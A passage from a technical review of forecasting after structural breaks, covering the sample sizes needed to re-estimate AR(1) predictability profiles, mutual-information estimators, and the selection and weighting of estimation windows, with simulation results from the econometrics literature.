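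False alarms would be a serious problem at the scale of Catt's study. With one false alarm per 1,000 months for each series, a company monitoring 47,992 monthly series would get about 48 false alarms every month, and more if it watched 18 horizons for each series. Catt recommends a test that shuffles the data to see whether predictability at a horizon differs from zero, but this cannot show whether predictability has changed. To test for a change, a forecaster would need to simulate how much the estimated profile varies when the process stays the same.

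Researchers could test the idea on simulated series with known breaks and compare its detection delays with those of existing monitors at the same false alarm rate.

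## How much post-break data re-estimation needs

A forecaster who knows exactly when a break occurred and re-estimates using only the data since then needs between about five and almost a thousand observations. The number depends on whether the aim is a workable forecast or an accurate profile, and on how persistent the new regime is.

### The precision of estimated persistence

In an AR(1), the estimate of $\phi$ from n observations has a standard error of about

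$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\phi^2}{n}}$$

If persistence has fallen to 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is 0.16 with 30 observations, 0.09 with 100 and 0.05 with 300. The standard error of F(1) is found by multiplying these by the slope of F(1) with respect to $\phi$, which is $\phi/(1-\phi^2)$, or 0.67 here. With 30 observations, F(1) has a standard error of 0.11 nats, compared with a true value of only 0.14.

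The table also gives the number of usable horizons (those above 0.05 nats) at the two ends of the 95% interval for $\phi$.

| True persistence | Observations | Standard error of $\phi$ | F(1), true value | Standard error of F(1) | Usable horizons, true number | Usable horizons, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
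| 0.5 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 11 | 3 to unlimited |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 11 | 5 to 80 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 11 | 7 to 22 |

The standard error of $\phi$ is smaller in the persistent regime, but the number of usable horizons is much less certain, because when $\phi$ is near 1, a small change in it greatly changes how long shocks last. A forecaster can therefore learn fairly quickly that a series has become less predictable, but needs decades of monthly data to learn how far ahead a newly persistent series is predictable.

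By the time the monitor described earlier detects the fall from 0.9 to 0.5, a forecaster has about 65 post-break observations. With that many, the estimate of F(1) still has a standard error of 0.07 nats, half the true value.

### Short samples understate persistence

Least squares also underestimates persistence in short samples. A persistent series can stay on one side of its true mean for a long time. The forecaster doesn't know the true mean, so they subtract the sample mean instead. Because the sample mean lies in the middle of the data, the series seems to return to its mean more often than it really does. Under a standard approximation from the 1950s, the bias is $-(1+3\phi)/n$.

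In *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2003) simulated 50,000 series for each of several breaks to compute the bias in estimated persistence. When persistence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the forecaster uses only post-break data, the estimate is too low by an average of 0.39 with 10 observations, 0.14 with 30 and 0.04 with 100.

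With 30 observations, the average estimate is 0.76. A profile computed from that value starts at 0.42 nats instead of 0.83 and has four usable horizons instead of eleven. The bias in the estimate is larger than the standard error of 0.08, and averaging over many series would not remove it. Adding $(1+3\hat\phi)/n$ to the estimate $\hat\phi$ corrects about three quarters of the bias in this case and raises the standard error by only about 10%.

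Where there is little or no predictability, short samples overestimate it instead. The Gaussian formula squares the estimated autocorrelation, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. For white noise, the average estimate is about $1/(2n)$ nats at each horizon, or 0.017 nats with 30 observations. Because short samples also underestimate high predictability, they tend to flatten the profile.

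### Estimating a profile without a model

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the series is a Gaussian AR(1), but a break may change even the form of the dependence. The usual way to estimate mutual information without assuming a form is the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, described in *Estimating Mutual Information*.

To estimate F(h) for the current value alone, the forecaster plots each pair $(Y_t, Y_{t+h})$ as a point in a plane. For each point, the method finds the k-th nearest neighbour, where distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. It then counts the other points whose horizontal coordinate is closer than that distance, $n_x$, and those whose vertical coordinate is, $n_y$. With N pairs, the estimate is

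$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle\psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all points, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and k is 10. If $n_x$ and $n_y$ are both 100, a tenth of the points are close horizontally and a tenth vertically. Under independence, about a hundredth of the points, or ten, would be close both ways. That matches k, so the estimate is about zero. If $n_x$ and $n_y$ are only 50, then under independence only 2.5 points would be close both ways. That is fewer than k, and the estimate is about 1.3 nats.

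The method uses small neighbourhoods where data are dense and large ones where they are sparse. Its main error comes from treating the density as constant within each neighbourhood. A smaller k shrinks the neighbourhoods and reduces this bias, but makes the estimate noisier. For independent variables, Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimates averaged zero in every case they tried, but could not prove that this always holds. The method therefore seems to avoid the upward bias that comes from squaring autocorrelations.

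Catt takes the median of the estimates for k = 3, 5 and 10. In tests on simulated series with known mutual information, the mean absolute error was 0.027 nats for series of length 240, 0.041 for length 120 and 0.065 with 30 pairs. The last error exceeds the 0.05-nat threshold for a usable horizon.

These averages cover many combinations of process and horizon, some with no dependence at all, so they are not suitable as error bars for a single series. With $\phi = 0.9$ and 240 observations, F(1) has a standard error of 0.13 nats even for a forecaster who knows the series is an AR(1), and we shouldn't expect a method that assumes less to do better.

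Catt recommends at least 200 observations, no more than three lags in the information set, and horizons short enough to leave enough pairs. 200 monthly observations take almost 17 years to collect. His own study of the M4 data included series as short as 48 months. That is defensible because he only needed to rank series by predictability, and in his simulations the rank correlation between estimated and true values was still around 0.9 for short series. But a forecaster with one post-break series has no others to rank it against and needs the predictability value itself.

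Rounded data can also bias the estimate. In 9.1% of the series-horizon combinations in the M4 data, some pair of values occurred at least four times. The distance to the third neighbour is then zero for those points, which inflates the estimate. Catt avoids this by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each series. A forecaster would need to do the same for, say, an interest rate that a central bank holds constant for months after a policy change.

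### Strong dependence and extra lags

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, showed that nearest-neighbour methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. This is because, in the formula above, the estimate cannot exceed $\psi(N) - \psi(k+1)$. Even with perfect dependence, the k − 1 nearer neighbours count towards both $n_x$ and $n_y$, and the k-th counts towards one of them. Raising this limit by one nat takes about 2.7 times as many pairs.

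With 30 pairs and k = 10, the estimate cannot exceed 1.03 nats, which is less than the 1.16 nats of one-step predictability in an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.95$. Catt's median over three values of k raises this ceiling to about 1.7 nats, but that is still close to the median one-month estimates in the M4 data, which range from 1.27 to 1.61 nats across categories.

Adding lags to the information set requires even more data. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the method converges to the true value for independent samples and derived a bound on its error. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives the bound on the bias as roughly $n^{-1/d}$, where n is the sample size and d is the number of variables, including the outcome. Halving this bound takes $2^d$ times as much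 data, which is 4 times as much with one lag, 16 times with three, and about 16,000 times with the thirteen lags of Catt's seasonal example.

These are upper bounds, so actual errors may shrink faster, but they still explain why Catt stops at three lags. A forecaster who knows the form of the seasonal model can estimate its profile from two coefficients, so assuming a model is often the only practical option soon after a break.

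### Long horizons and seasonal lags

A sample of n observations contains n − h pairs that are h steps apart. For example, 48 months of data give 47 pairs one month apart but only 30 pairs eighteen months apart.

Predictability is also usually lower at long horizons, so the estimate must be more precise to distinguish it from zero. Predictability of 0.05 nats corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. A forecaster needs about 80 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation in a 5% test. For 0.01 nats, the forecaster needs about 390.

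Pairs from a time series are not independent, although Kraskov and colleagues assume that they are. In a persistent series, the pair that starts today is nearly the same as the one that starts tomorrow. At long lags, the sampling variance of the autocorrelation is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\phi^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

This is 1.7 for $\phi = 0.5$ and 9.5 for $\phi = 0.9$. In the second case, 100 observations are equivalent to about ten independent pairs. The Gaussian formula then gives about 0.05 nats on average even at a horizon so long that the true predictability is zero, so the forecaster would often count such a horizon as usable.

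The problem is worse for seasonal lags. Five years of monthly data contain 48 pairs twelve months apart, but only four year-to-year changes for each calendar month. Forecasters often estimate a separate mean for each calendar month too, which causes a large bias with so few years. If the true seasonal coefficient is 0.8, the estimate is too low by roughly 0.25 with ten years of data and 0.1 with twenty. In Catt's seasonal example, ten years of data would reduce the apparent twelve-month predictability from 0.51 nats to about 0.18. A forecaster could easily conclude, wrongly, that the break had weakened the seasonal pattern.

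### How much old data to keep for forecasting

A forecaster who only wants a low MSFE can tolerate some bias, so they can use data from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out how much of this data to use when the break date is known.

Take a regression with one predictor, in which the predictor and the shocks both have mean zero and variance 1. The coefficient changed by $\delta$ at the break. The forecaster has $v_2$ observations from after the break and adds $v_1$ from just before it. The estimate is then approximately a weighted average of the old and new coefficients, with a weight of $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$ on the old one, so

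$$\text{MSFE} \approx 1 + \delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{v_1+v_2}$$

The second term is the squared bias, which grows as the forecaster adds old data. The third is the estimation variance, which shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to $v_1$ to zero gives the best number of old observations:

$$v_1 = \frac{v_2}{2\delta^2v_2 - 1}$$

If $2\delta^2v_2$ is 1 or less, the variance always falls faster than the bias grows, and the forecaster should use all the old data.

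Pesaran and Timmermann also derive an exact formula for normally distributed data. With $v = v_1+v_2$, it is

$$\text{MSFE} = 1 + \delta^2\,\frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)} + \frac{1}{v-2}$$

The table applies the exact formula to a forecaster with 20 post-break observations.

| Change in coefficient | Best number of old observations | MSFE, no old data | MSFE, best number | MSFE, 100 old observations |
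|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | 1.056 | 1.010 | 1.015 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 1.056 | 1.035 | 1.036 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.056 | 1.047 | 1.071 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.056 | 1.054 | 1.183 |

More than two thirds of the ideal sample comes from the old regime when the change is 0.2, but almost none does when the change is 0.5. The gains from choosing the best number of old observations are small. Even for the change of 0.2, adding 43 old observations lowers the MSFE by only 2%.

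As post-break data accumulate, the best number of old observations to include falls but never reaches zero. For a change of $\delta = 0.2$, it is 43 with 20 post-break observations and 18 with 50, and it eventually settles near $1/(2\delta^2)$, or about 12, by which point the old data make almost no difference.

The break may also change the variance of the shocks. If the shocks were smaller before the break, the old data are more informative and the forecaster should use more of them. If the shocks were much larger, the forecaster may do best to use none of the old data.

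The forecaster's main practical difficulty is not knowing $\delta$. An estimate of the new coefficient from 20 observations has a standard error of about 0.22, so a change of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.5. Using 43 old observations when the change is really 0.5 raises the MSFE by 8% relative to the best choice, while using only two when the change is really 0.2 raises it by 1.5%. An unsure forecaster should therefore keep less old data. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, estimating the best number of old observations to keep usually gave slightly worse forecasts than using only the post-break sample.

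### When the predictor is the series' own past

The calculation above assumes that past shocks do not affect the predictor. In an autoregression they do, because the predictor is the previous value of the series. The estimate is then biased even if it uses only post-break data, and adding some pre-break data can reduce the bias.

That depends on the direction of the break. The next table shows the average error in estimated persistence from Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of autoregressions with 20 post-break observations.

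| Old observations added | Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | Persistence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| 30 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 0.24 | −0.23 |

After a fall in the true value, old data push the estimate up towards 0.9, which offsets the downward bias of the short sample. Five old observations cancel that bias almost exactly. But the old regime is more variable, so its data soon dominate, and with 30 old observations the estimate is far too high. After a rise, old data pull the estimate down, in the same direction as the small-sample bias. The old regime is then less variable and has little weight, so its data make the estimate neither much worse nor much better.

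A forecaster who discards the old data replaces one downward bias with another of similar size. This may partly explain why Kruse found no strategy that beat the full-sample model after a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

Forecast accuracy depends only loosely on the bias in estimated persistence. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that even with this bias, forecasts are still right on average if the mean has not changed and the shocks are symmetric, because errors above and below the mean cancel. Pre-break data can also improve forecasts by improving the estimate of the mean, which is very imprecise in a short sample from a persistent series.

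Their simulations of a mean shift show how much pre-break data can help. The mean rises from 1 to 2, $\phi$ is 0.9 throughout and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1. With 20 post-break observations, adding 100 pre-break ones lowers the MSFE from 1.16 to 1.03. As shown earlier, a shift of this size biases one-step forecasts by only 0.1 when $\phi$ is 0.9, so the old data do little harm. The result would not hold for a much larger shift or a less persistent series.

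Pesaran and Timmermann find that when persistence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, including 10 to 20 pre-break observations gives the best forecasts on average. When persistence rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and there are 20 post-break observations, five pre-break observations work best among the numbers they tried, and using 100 raises the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) from 1.13 to 1.48.

### Enough to forecast, but not to measure

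In their work on estimation windows, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a minimum of two to three observations per parameter. An AR(1) with an intercept has two coefficients, so it needs at least four to six observations. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, repeats this minimum and notes that forecasters therefore cannot rely on post-break data alone just after a break.

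The minimum only prevents the worst forecasts. With 40 observations, estimating the two coefficients of an AR(1) still adds about 5% to the one-step MSFE. The increase is larger for persistent series in short samples. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with $\phi = 0.9$, it is 32% with 10 observations, 16% with 20 and 6% with 50.

A profile needs much more data than a forecast because small errors in the estimated persistence affect it more. An error of e adds $e^2V$ to the one-step MSFE, where V is the variance of the series, but changes the estimated profile roughly in proportion to e. With $\phi = 0.5$ and 30 observations, an error of one standard error raises the MSFE by about 3%, but it changes the estimate of F(1) from 0.14 nats to either 0.06 or 0.28.

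The sample that gives the best forecast can give a badly wrong predictability profile. Suppose persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, there are 20 post-break observations, and the latest value is one standard deviation of the shocks above the mean. Pesaran and Timmermann tried adding different numbers of pre-break observations, and the best forecast came from adding 50, which cut the MSFE from 1.14 to 1.08. But the average persistence estimate is then 0.80, so the profile starts at 0.51 nats instead of 0.22 and has five usable horizons instead of two. A forecaster should therefore choose one sample for forecasting and another for estimating the profile.

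A short post-break sample of economic data also consists largely of recent figures that statistical agencies will revise. In Hännikäinen's simulations, the first revision has a standard deviation equal to 40% of that of the first-release data. If the revision removes pure measurement noise, that noise accounts for 16% of the variance of the first releases and would reduce an autocorrelation of 0.5 to 0.42 and F(1) from 0.14 nats to 0.10. Collecting more first-release data would not correct this error.

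The table lists how much post-break data different aims require when the break date is known and the forecaster uses no older data.

| Aim | Observations needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a forecasting model at all | 2–3 per parameter | Rule of thumb; forecasts may still be poor |
| One-step MSFE within 5% of the minimum | About 40 | AR(1) with estimated mean; about 55 if $\phi = 0.9$ |
| 80% chance of distinguishing 0.05 nats from zero | About 80 pairs | Gaussian data, independent pairs |
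| Standard error of F(1) equal to a fifth of its value, $\phi = 0.9$ | About 155 | Gaussian AR(1); ignores small-sample bias |
| Standard error of F(1) equal to a fifth of its value, $\phi = 0.5$ | About 400 | Gaussian AR(1); ignores small-sample bias |
| Profile without an assumed model | At least 200 | Catt's guideline; at most three lags, horizons short relative to the sample |
| 95% interval that excludes a second usable horizon, $\phi = 0.5$ | About 940 | Gaussian AR(1), 0.05-nat threshold |

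## Choosing and weighting data after a break

The sample sizes above assume that the forecaster knows when the break occurred and can wait for more data. Usually the next forecast is due now, and the forecaster has only a rough idea of when the break occurred and how large it was. The methods differ mainly in how much they depend on estimating the break's date and size.

### Choosing a single window

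The most direct method is to estimate the break date, usually with Bai and Perron's procedure, and fit the model only to later data. This gives accurate forecasts when the date is right. But when Pesaran and Timmermann simulated large breaks after 75 of 100 observations, the average estimated date was 62, so the supposed post-break sample contained about 13 observations from the old regime.

A rolling window avoids estimating the break date by always using the latest m observations. Suppose the mean of a series of independent values has shifted by one standard deviation, and ten observations have arrived since. Forecasting with the average of the latest 20 values gives a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 1.30 times the noise variance, compared with 1.71 for the latest 60 and 1.82 for a full sample of 100. Once both windows contain only post-break data, estimation error raises the MSFE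 above the noise variance by 5% for the 20-value window and by less than 2% for the 60-value window. The forecaster therefore has to guess how often breaks will occur before choosing m.

With cross-validation, the forecaster chooses the estimation window by recent forecast performance. The forecaster sets aside the last part of the sample, say 25%, and forecasts each observation in it using data from a given starting date up to the previous period. The forecaster repeats this for every possible starting date and uses the one with the lowest mean squared forecast error (MSFE). This does not require an estimate of the break date, although having an estimate can narrow the search.

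This method is slow to react to recent breaks. Pesaran and Timmermann required at least 10% of the sample for estimation and 25% for scoring. With 100 observations, the shortest window they could choose had about 35 observations. If the break occurred 25 observations ago, every candidate window includes at least ten from the old regime. A shorter scoring period would allow shorter windows, but chance would have more influence on which one is chosen.

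### Averaging forecasts over many windows

A forecaster can fit the same model to many windows, all ending today, and average the forecasts instead of picking one window. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) shows that after a single shift in the mean, the average forecast always has a smaller bias than the longest window's forecast. This is because each forecast's bias is proportional to the share of data in its window that predates the shift, and the longest window has the largest share.

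Averaging over window lengths gives recent observations more weight. With 100 observations and windows of every length from 10 to 100, each of the latest ten observations gets a weight of 2.6% and the oldest gets about 0.01%. The length of the shortest window is the only setting that matters much.

Suppose the mean may have shifted ten observations ago and the shortest window has five observations. If it shifted by one standard deviation, averaging across windows lowers the MSFE from 1.82 to 1.51 times the noise variance. Someone who knew the break date could get 1.10 by using only the last ten observations. Averaging therefore leaves most of the extra error from a large break, but it raises the MSFE by less than 1% if there was no shift.

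Forecasters do not know the date of the break, so Pesaran and Pick also compared averaging with post-break forecasts based on an estimated date. Averaging did better for shifts of up to 0.75 standard deviations, and the post-break forecasts did better for a shift of one standard deviation.

They then forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices. Averaging gave an MSFE about 6% lower than using only the data after the last estimated break, and the difference was statistically significant for 40% to 45% of the indices. However, using all the data did almost as well, and the difference from averaging was not significant for any index. These results are better evidence against estimating break dates in noisy data than for averaging.

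### Exponential down-weighting

Exponential down-weighting multiplies an observation's weight by a factor $\gamma$ for each period that passes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an observation from ten periods ago counts 60% as much as the latest one. The forecaster chooses $\gamma$ and estimates the model with these weights.

This is nearly optimal if the mean drifts a little every period. The best $\gamma$ then depends on the size of the steps relative to the noise. $\gamma = 0.9$ suits steps with a standard deviation about 11% of the noise's, and $\gamma = 0.95$ suits steps of about 5%.

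After a single break, no fixed value of $\gamma$ works well for long. If the break was ten observations ago and the record is long, $\gamma = 0.95$ leaves 60% of the total weight on the old regime. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.8 cuts this to 11%, but the estimate is then never more precise than an average of nine observations.

Estimating the down-weighting rate $\gamma$ can make forecasts worse. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, forecast GDP growth in nine industrial economies from the slope of the yield curve. When they chose $\gamma$ separately for each country by cross-validation, the average one-quarter-ahead MSFE was 2.6 to 4.4 times that of the full-sample forecast, depending on how they weighted the countries. When they instead used the average of the nine rates for every country, the MSFE was 8% to 12% lower than that of the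 full-sample forecast.

### Optimal weights

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich also derived the weights that minimise the MSFE. Suppose the mean of a series shifted once, by $\delta$ standard deviations of the noise. There are $v_1$ observations from before the break and $v_2$ from after it, and $v = v_1 + v_2$. All old observations should get one weight and all new observations another:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{v + v_1v_2\delta^2}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 + v_1\delta^2}{v + v_1v_2\delta^2}$$

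With 90 old observations, 10 new ones and a shift of one standard deviation, each new observation gets 9.1% of the weight and each old one gets 0.1%, so the old data get 9% in total. If the shift is half a standard deviation, the old data get 28%.

We can see where this comes from by supposing that the old data are plentiful enough to reveal the old mean exactly. The forecaster combines the old mean, which is off by $\delta$, with the average of the new data, which has a variance of $1/v_2$. Putting a weight of $1/(1+v_2\delta^2)$ on the old mean and the rest on the new average minimises the expected squared error. More old data cannot reduce this error further because the old mean is already known exactly but is out of date.

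The formula is similar for a regression with one predictor, and it gives old observations more weight if their shocks were smaller. The derivation excludes autoregressions, but simulations by Pesaran and colleagues suggest that the weights also help for them.

When a series has several breaks, the newest data may not get the largest weights. Suppose a series of 100 observations has breaks after observations 30 and 60. Its mean was half a standard deviation below the current level in the first regime and 1.5 standard deviations above it in the second. The optimal weights are then 1.4% for each observation in the first regime, 0.5% in the second and 1.1% in the current one. Observations from the first regime get the largest weights because their low values help to cancel the high values from the second.

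All these weights depend on the date and size of the break. For an unknown date, Pesaran and colleagues average the optimal weights over all possible dates, treating each as equally likely. For a sample of n observations, the weight on observation t is then roughly

$$-\frac{\ln(1 - t/n)}{n}$$

With 100 observations, the latest gets a weight of about 4.5%, the one ten periods earlier 2.3% and the one in the middle 0.7%. This approximation doesn't depend on the size of the break and becomes accurate in large samples. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that getting the break's date right generally matters more than getting its size right.

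The methods were tested on simulated series of 100 observations whose mean shifted ten observations before the end. The table gives each method's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) relative to the full-sample average's.

| Method | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, true date and size | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Optimal weights, estimated date and size | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
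| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Weights for an unknown date | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Weights for a date in the last quarter of the sample | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Average over windows | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Exponential weights, estimated rate | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Estimating the break date makes forecasts worse for the smallest shift and works nearly perfectly for the largest. The fifth row is the most useful in practice. A forecaster who knows only that the break came in the last quarter of the sample does almost as well with the small shift as someone who knows its exact date and size. News of a policy change or of a new way of measuring the series can provide such a rough date.

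In forecasts of GDP growth one quarter ahead, the weights for an unknown break date lowered the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 9% to 11% relative to the full sample, while using only data after the last estimated break raised it by 11% to 19%. Four quarters ahead, the weights lowered the MSFE by only 1% to 3%, and the gain was no longer significant. In 2001–2006, however, the same weights raised the four-quarter MSFE by 10% to 32%.

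### Large breaks, small breaks and changes in variance

Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated breaks in the coefficients rather than in the mean. In their model, a series depends on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on the last value of a persistent predictor, with a coefficient of 1. They ran 5,000 simulations for each kind of break. The table gives MSFEs relative to the MSFE from estimating on the full sample, for samples of 100 observations with a break after the 75th.

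| Break | Post-break data, estimated date | Cross-validation | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of shocks quadruples | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
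| Standard deviation of shocks halves | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Estimating the break date works best for the large breaks, and averaging works best for the smallest one. The break size below which averaging does better depends on the sample. With 200 observations and the break after 150, estimating the date also did better for the rise from 1 to 1.5, with a ratio of 0.70 against 0.76 for averaging. The gains are larger than in a plain AR(1) because the predictor makes the series vary much more, so a wrong coefficient causes larger errors.

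When only the variance changes, the full sample does best because the coefficients stay the same and every observation helps estimate them. The 21% loss after shocks quadruple probably comes from false alarms, in which a few huge shocks cause the procedure to wrongly detect a change in coefficients and discard most of the data.

Cross-validation does much better when the break is old enough that the scoring period lies entirely in the new regime. If persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the middle of the sample, cross-validation's ratio is 0.47, slightly better than the 0.49 from estimating the break date.

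Pesaran and Timmermann also tried estimating the break date, excluding windows that start after it, and giving more weight to the remaining windows with lower recent errors. This did distinctly worse than the other methods whenever the coefficients changed. For the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 after 75 observations, the ratio was 0.88, because every window in the average contained all the post-break data and most also contained a lot of pre-break data.

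### Is the break worth modelling?

A test for a break checks whether the parameters changed at all, but a forecaster needs to know whether they changed enough for post-break data to give a better forecast. Boot and Pick (2019) developed a test for this in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*

If the mean shifts at a known date, forecasts from the full sample and the post-break sample are equally accurate when the shift equals the standard error of the difference between the two regimes' averages. A larger shift favours the post-break sample. If the forecaster must estimate the date, forecasts from the post-break sample become less accurate, so the shift must be larger before that sample is the better choice.

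For a mean shift in 100 observations, the table converts Boot and Pick's results into standard deviations of the noise. The last column gives their 5% critical value for the largest Wald statistic, which is comparable to the critical value of 8.68 for the usual test with one coefficient.

| Break occurs after | Critical shift, known date | Critical shift, estimated date | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
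| 15 observations | 0.28 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| 50 observations | 0.20 | 0.39 | 16.7 |
| 85 observations | 0.28 | 0.33 | 11.4 |

Early breaks must be much larger than late ones to be worth modelling. After an early break, the search tends to place the date too late because it excludes the first 15% of the sample, so the forecaster discards good post-break data. After a late break, the search tends to place the date too early, which adds a few pre-break observations to a short post-break sample and may even help.

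As in the usual test, the forecaster takes the largest Wald statistic over all candidate dates, but compares it with the critical value for the date where it occurs. If the test rejects stability, the forecaster can use the post-break forecast alone or combine it with the full-sample forecast. The combination gives the full-sample forecast a weight of $1/(1+W)$, where W is the Wald statistic, and the post-break forecast the rest. These are the optimal weights of Pesaran and colleagues, with W in place of the unknown size of the break. Because W is the largest of many statistics, it usually overstates the size of the break, so the full-sample forecast gets too little weight.

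Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US series, using moving samples of 120 months and forecasts from 1970 to 2015. With an AR(1), the usual test found a break in the intercept in 21.9% of the samples, but theirs found a relevant break in only 10.2%. With six lags, the shares were 11.4% and 3.7%. Relevant breaks affected up to 70% of the samples in some labour market series but were almost absent from price and stock market series.

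When at least one test found a break, choosing the sample with Boot and Pick's test instead of the usual one lowered the MSFE by 5.2% for the AR(1) and by 7.1% for the model with six lags. This is good evidence that the usual test leads forecasters to discard too much data. Boot and Pick report a comparison only against the usual test, so we can't tell whether either test beats ignoring breaks. They also allowed only the intercept to change.

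The test is also less suitable for deciding whether to re-estimate a predictability profile, because it concerns the next forecast given the current values of the predictors. For example, if persistence falls while the series is at its mean, the test will tend not to reject, even though the whole profile has changed.

### Monitoring or robust methods?

Forecasters can also watch for a break and change their method only once they detect one. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared this with methods that always favour recent data. Their monitor adds up forecast errors, as in the CUSUM test, with thresholds that allow for repeated testing. After an alarm, the forecaster treats the alarm date as the break date, waits five periods, and then gradually moves from the full-sample forecast to one based on data since the alarm.

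The simulations use AR(1) series with a break at observation 110 and score forecasts between observations 100 and 150. The table shows each method's root mean squared forecast error relative to the full-sample model's. The mean shift is 1.2 standard deviations in a series with no persistence, and the monitor takes 20 periods to finish switching models.

| Method | No break, persistence 0.4 | Persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Persistence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Mean shifts |
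|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average over windows | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Slow exponential weights ($\gamma = 0.95$) | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Fast exponential weights ($\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.9) | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

Monitoring hardly helps when persistence changes, as we would expect from a CUSUM-type monitor. A monitor designed to detect changes in persistence would do better, but the delays calculated earlier suggest that its alarm would often come after most of a 40-period evaluation had passed. Eklund and colleagues also discard the data between the break and the alarm, a simplification that loses useful post-break observations.

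Averaging over windows is the best compromise here. It makes forecasts 1% worse when there is no break and improves them in the other three cases. Eklund and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for autoregressions with repeated breaks and reported broadly consistent results for many UK and US series.

The simulations show gains after the rise in persistence, whereas Kruse found the full-sample model hard to beat after a rise. The results probably differ because the simulated break is more recent. Kruse's breaks came near the middle of the sample, where pooling does little harm after a rise. Twenty periods after the simulated break, only 20 of the 130 observations come from the new regime, and a pooled estimate of persistence is about 0.52, far below the true 0.8.

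### Adaptive windows for financial risk

Banks forecast both the average outcome and how much they could lose. A common measure of potential loss is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small fraction of days. Breaks in variance greatly affect loss forecasts, so the finding that the full sample is best after a change in variance does not apply to them.

Each day, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose the longest window whose estimate still fits all the shorter, more recent windows acceptably. To test a window, they compare the loss of its estimate on each shorter window with the loss of the estimate fitted to that shorter window. If any of these differences exceeds a threshold, they reject the longer window.

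The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which resamples the data in the shorter window many times, re-estimates each time, and records how much worse each new estimate fits the original data than the original estimate does. The threshold is a high percentile of these differences, such as the 90th, so it indicates how much worse an estimate could fit through sampling error alone.

In the simplest case, an average scored by squared error, the difference in loss is the squared gap between the long window's average and the short window's. With the 90th percentile as the cutoff, the method rejects a long window if the gap exceeds about 1.64 standard errors of the short window's average. For a short window of 25 observations, that is 0.33 standard deviations of the data. If the mean shifted by one standard deviation 25 observations ago, the average of the last 100 is off by 0.75 standard deviations,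 so the method will usually reject that window.

Each comparison has a 10% chance of rejecting a window that contains no break, and a long window must pass many comparisons. The method therefore tends to choose shorter windows than necessary in calm periods. Raising the percentile reduces this problem but slows the response to real breaks.

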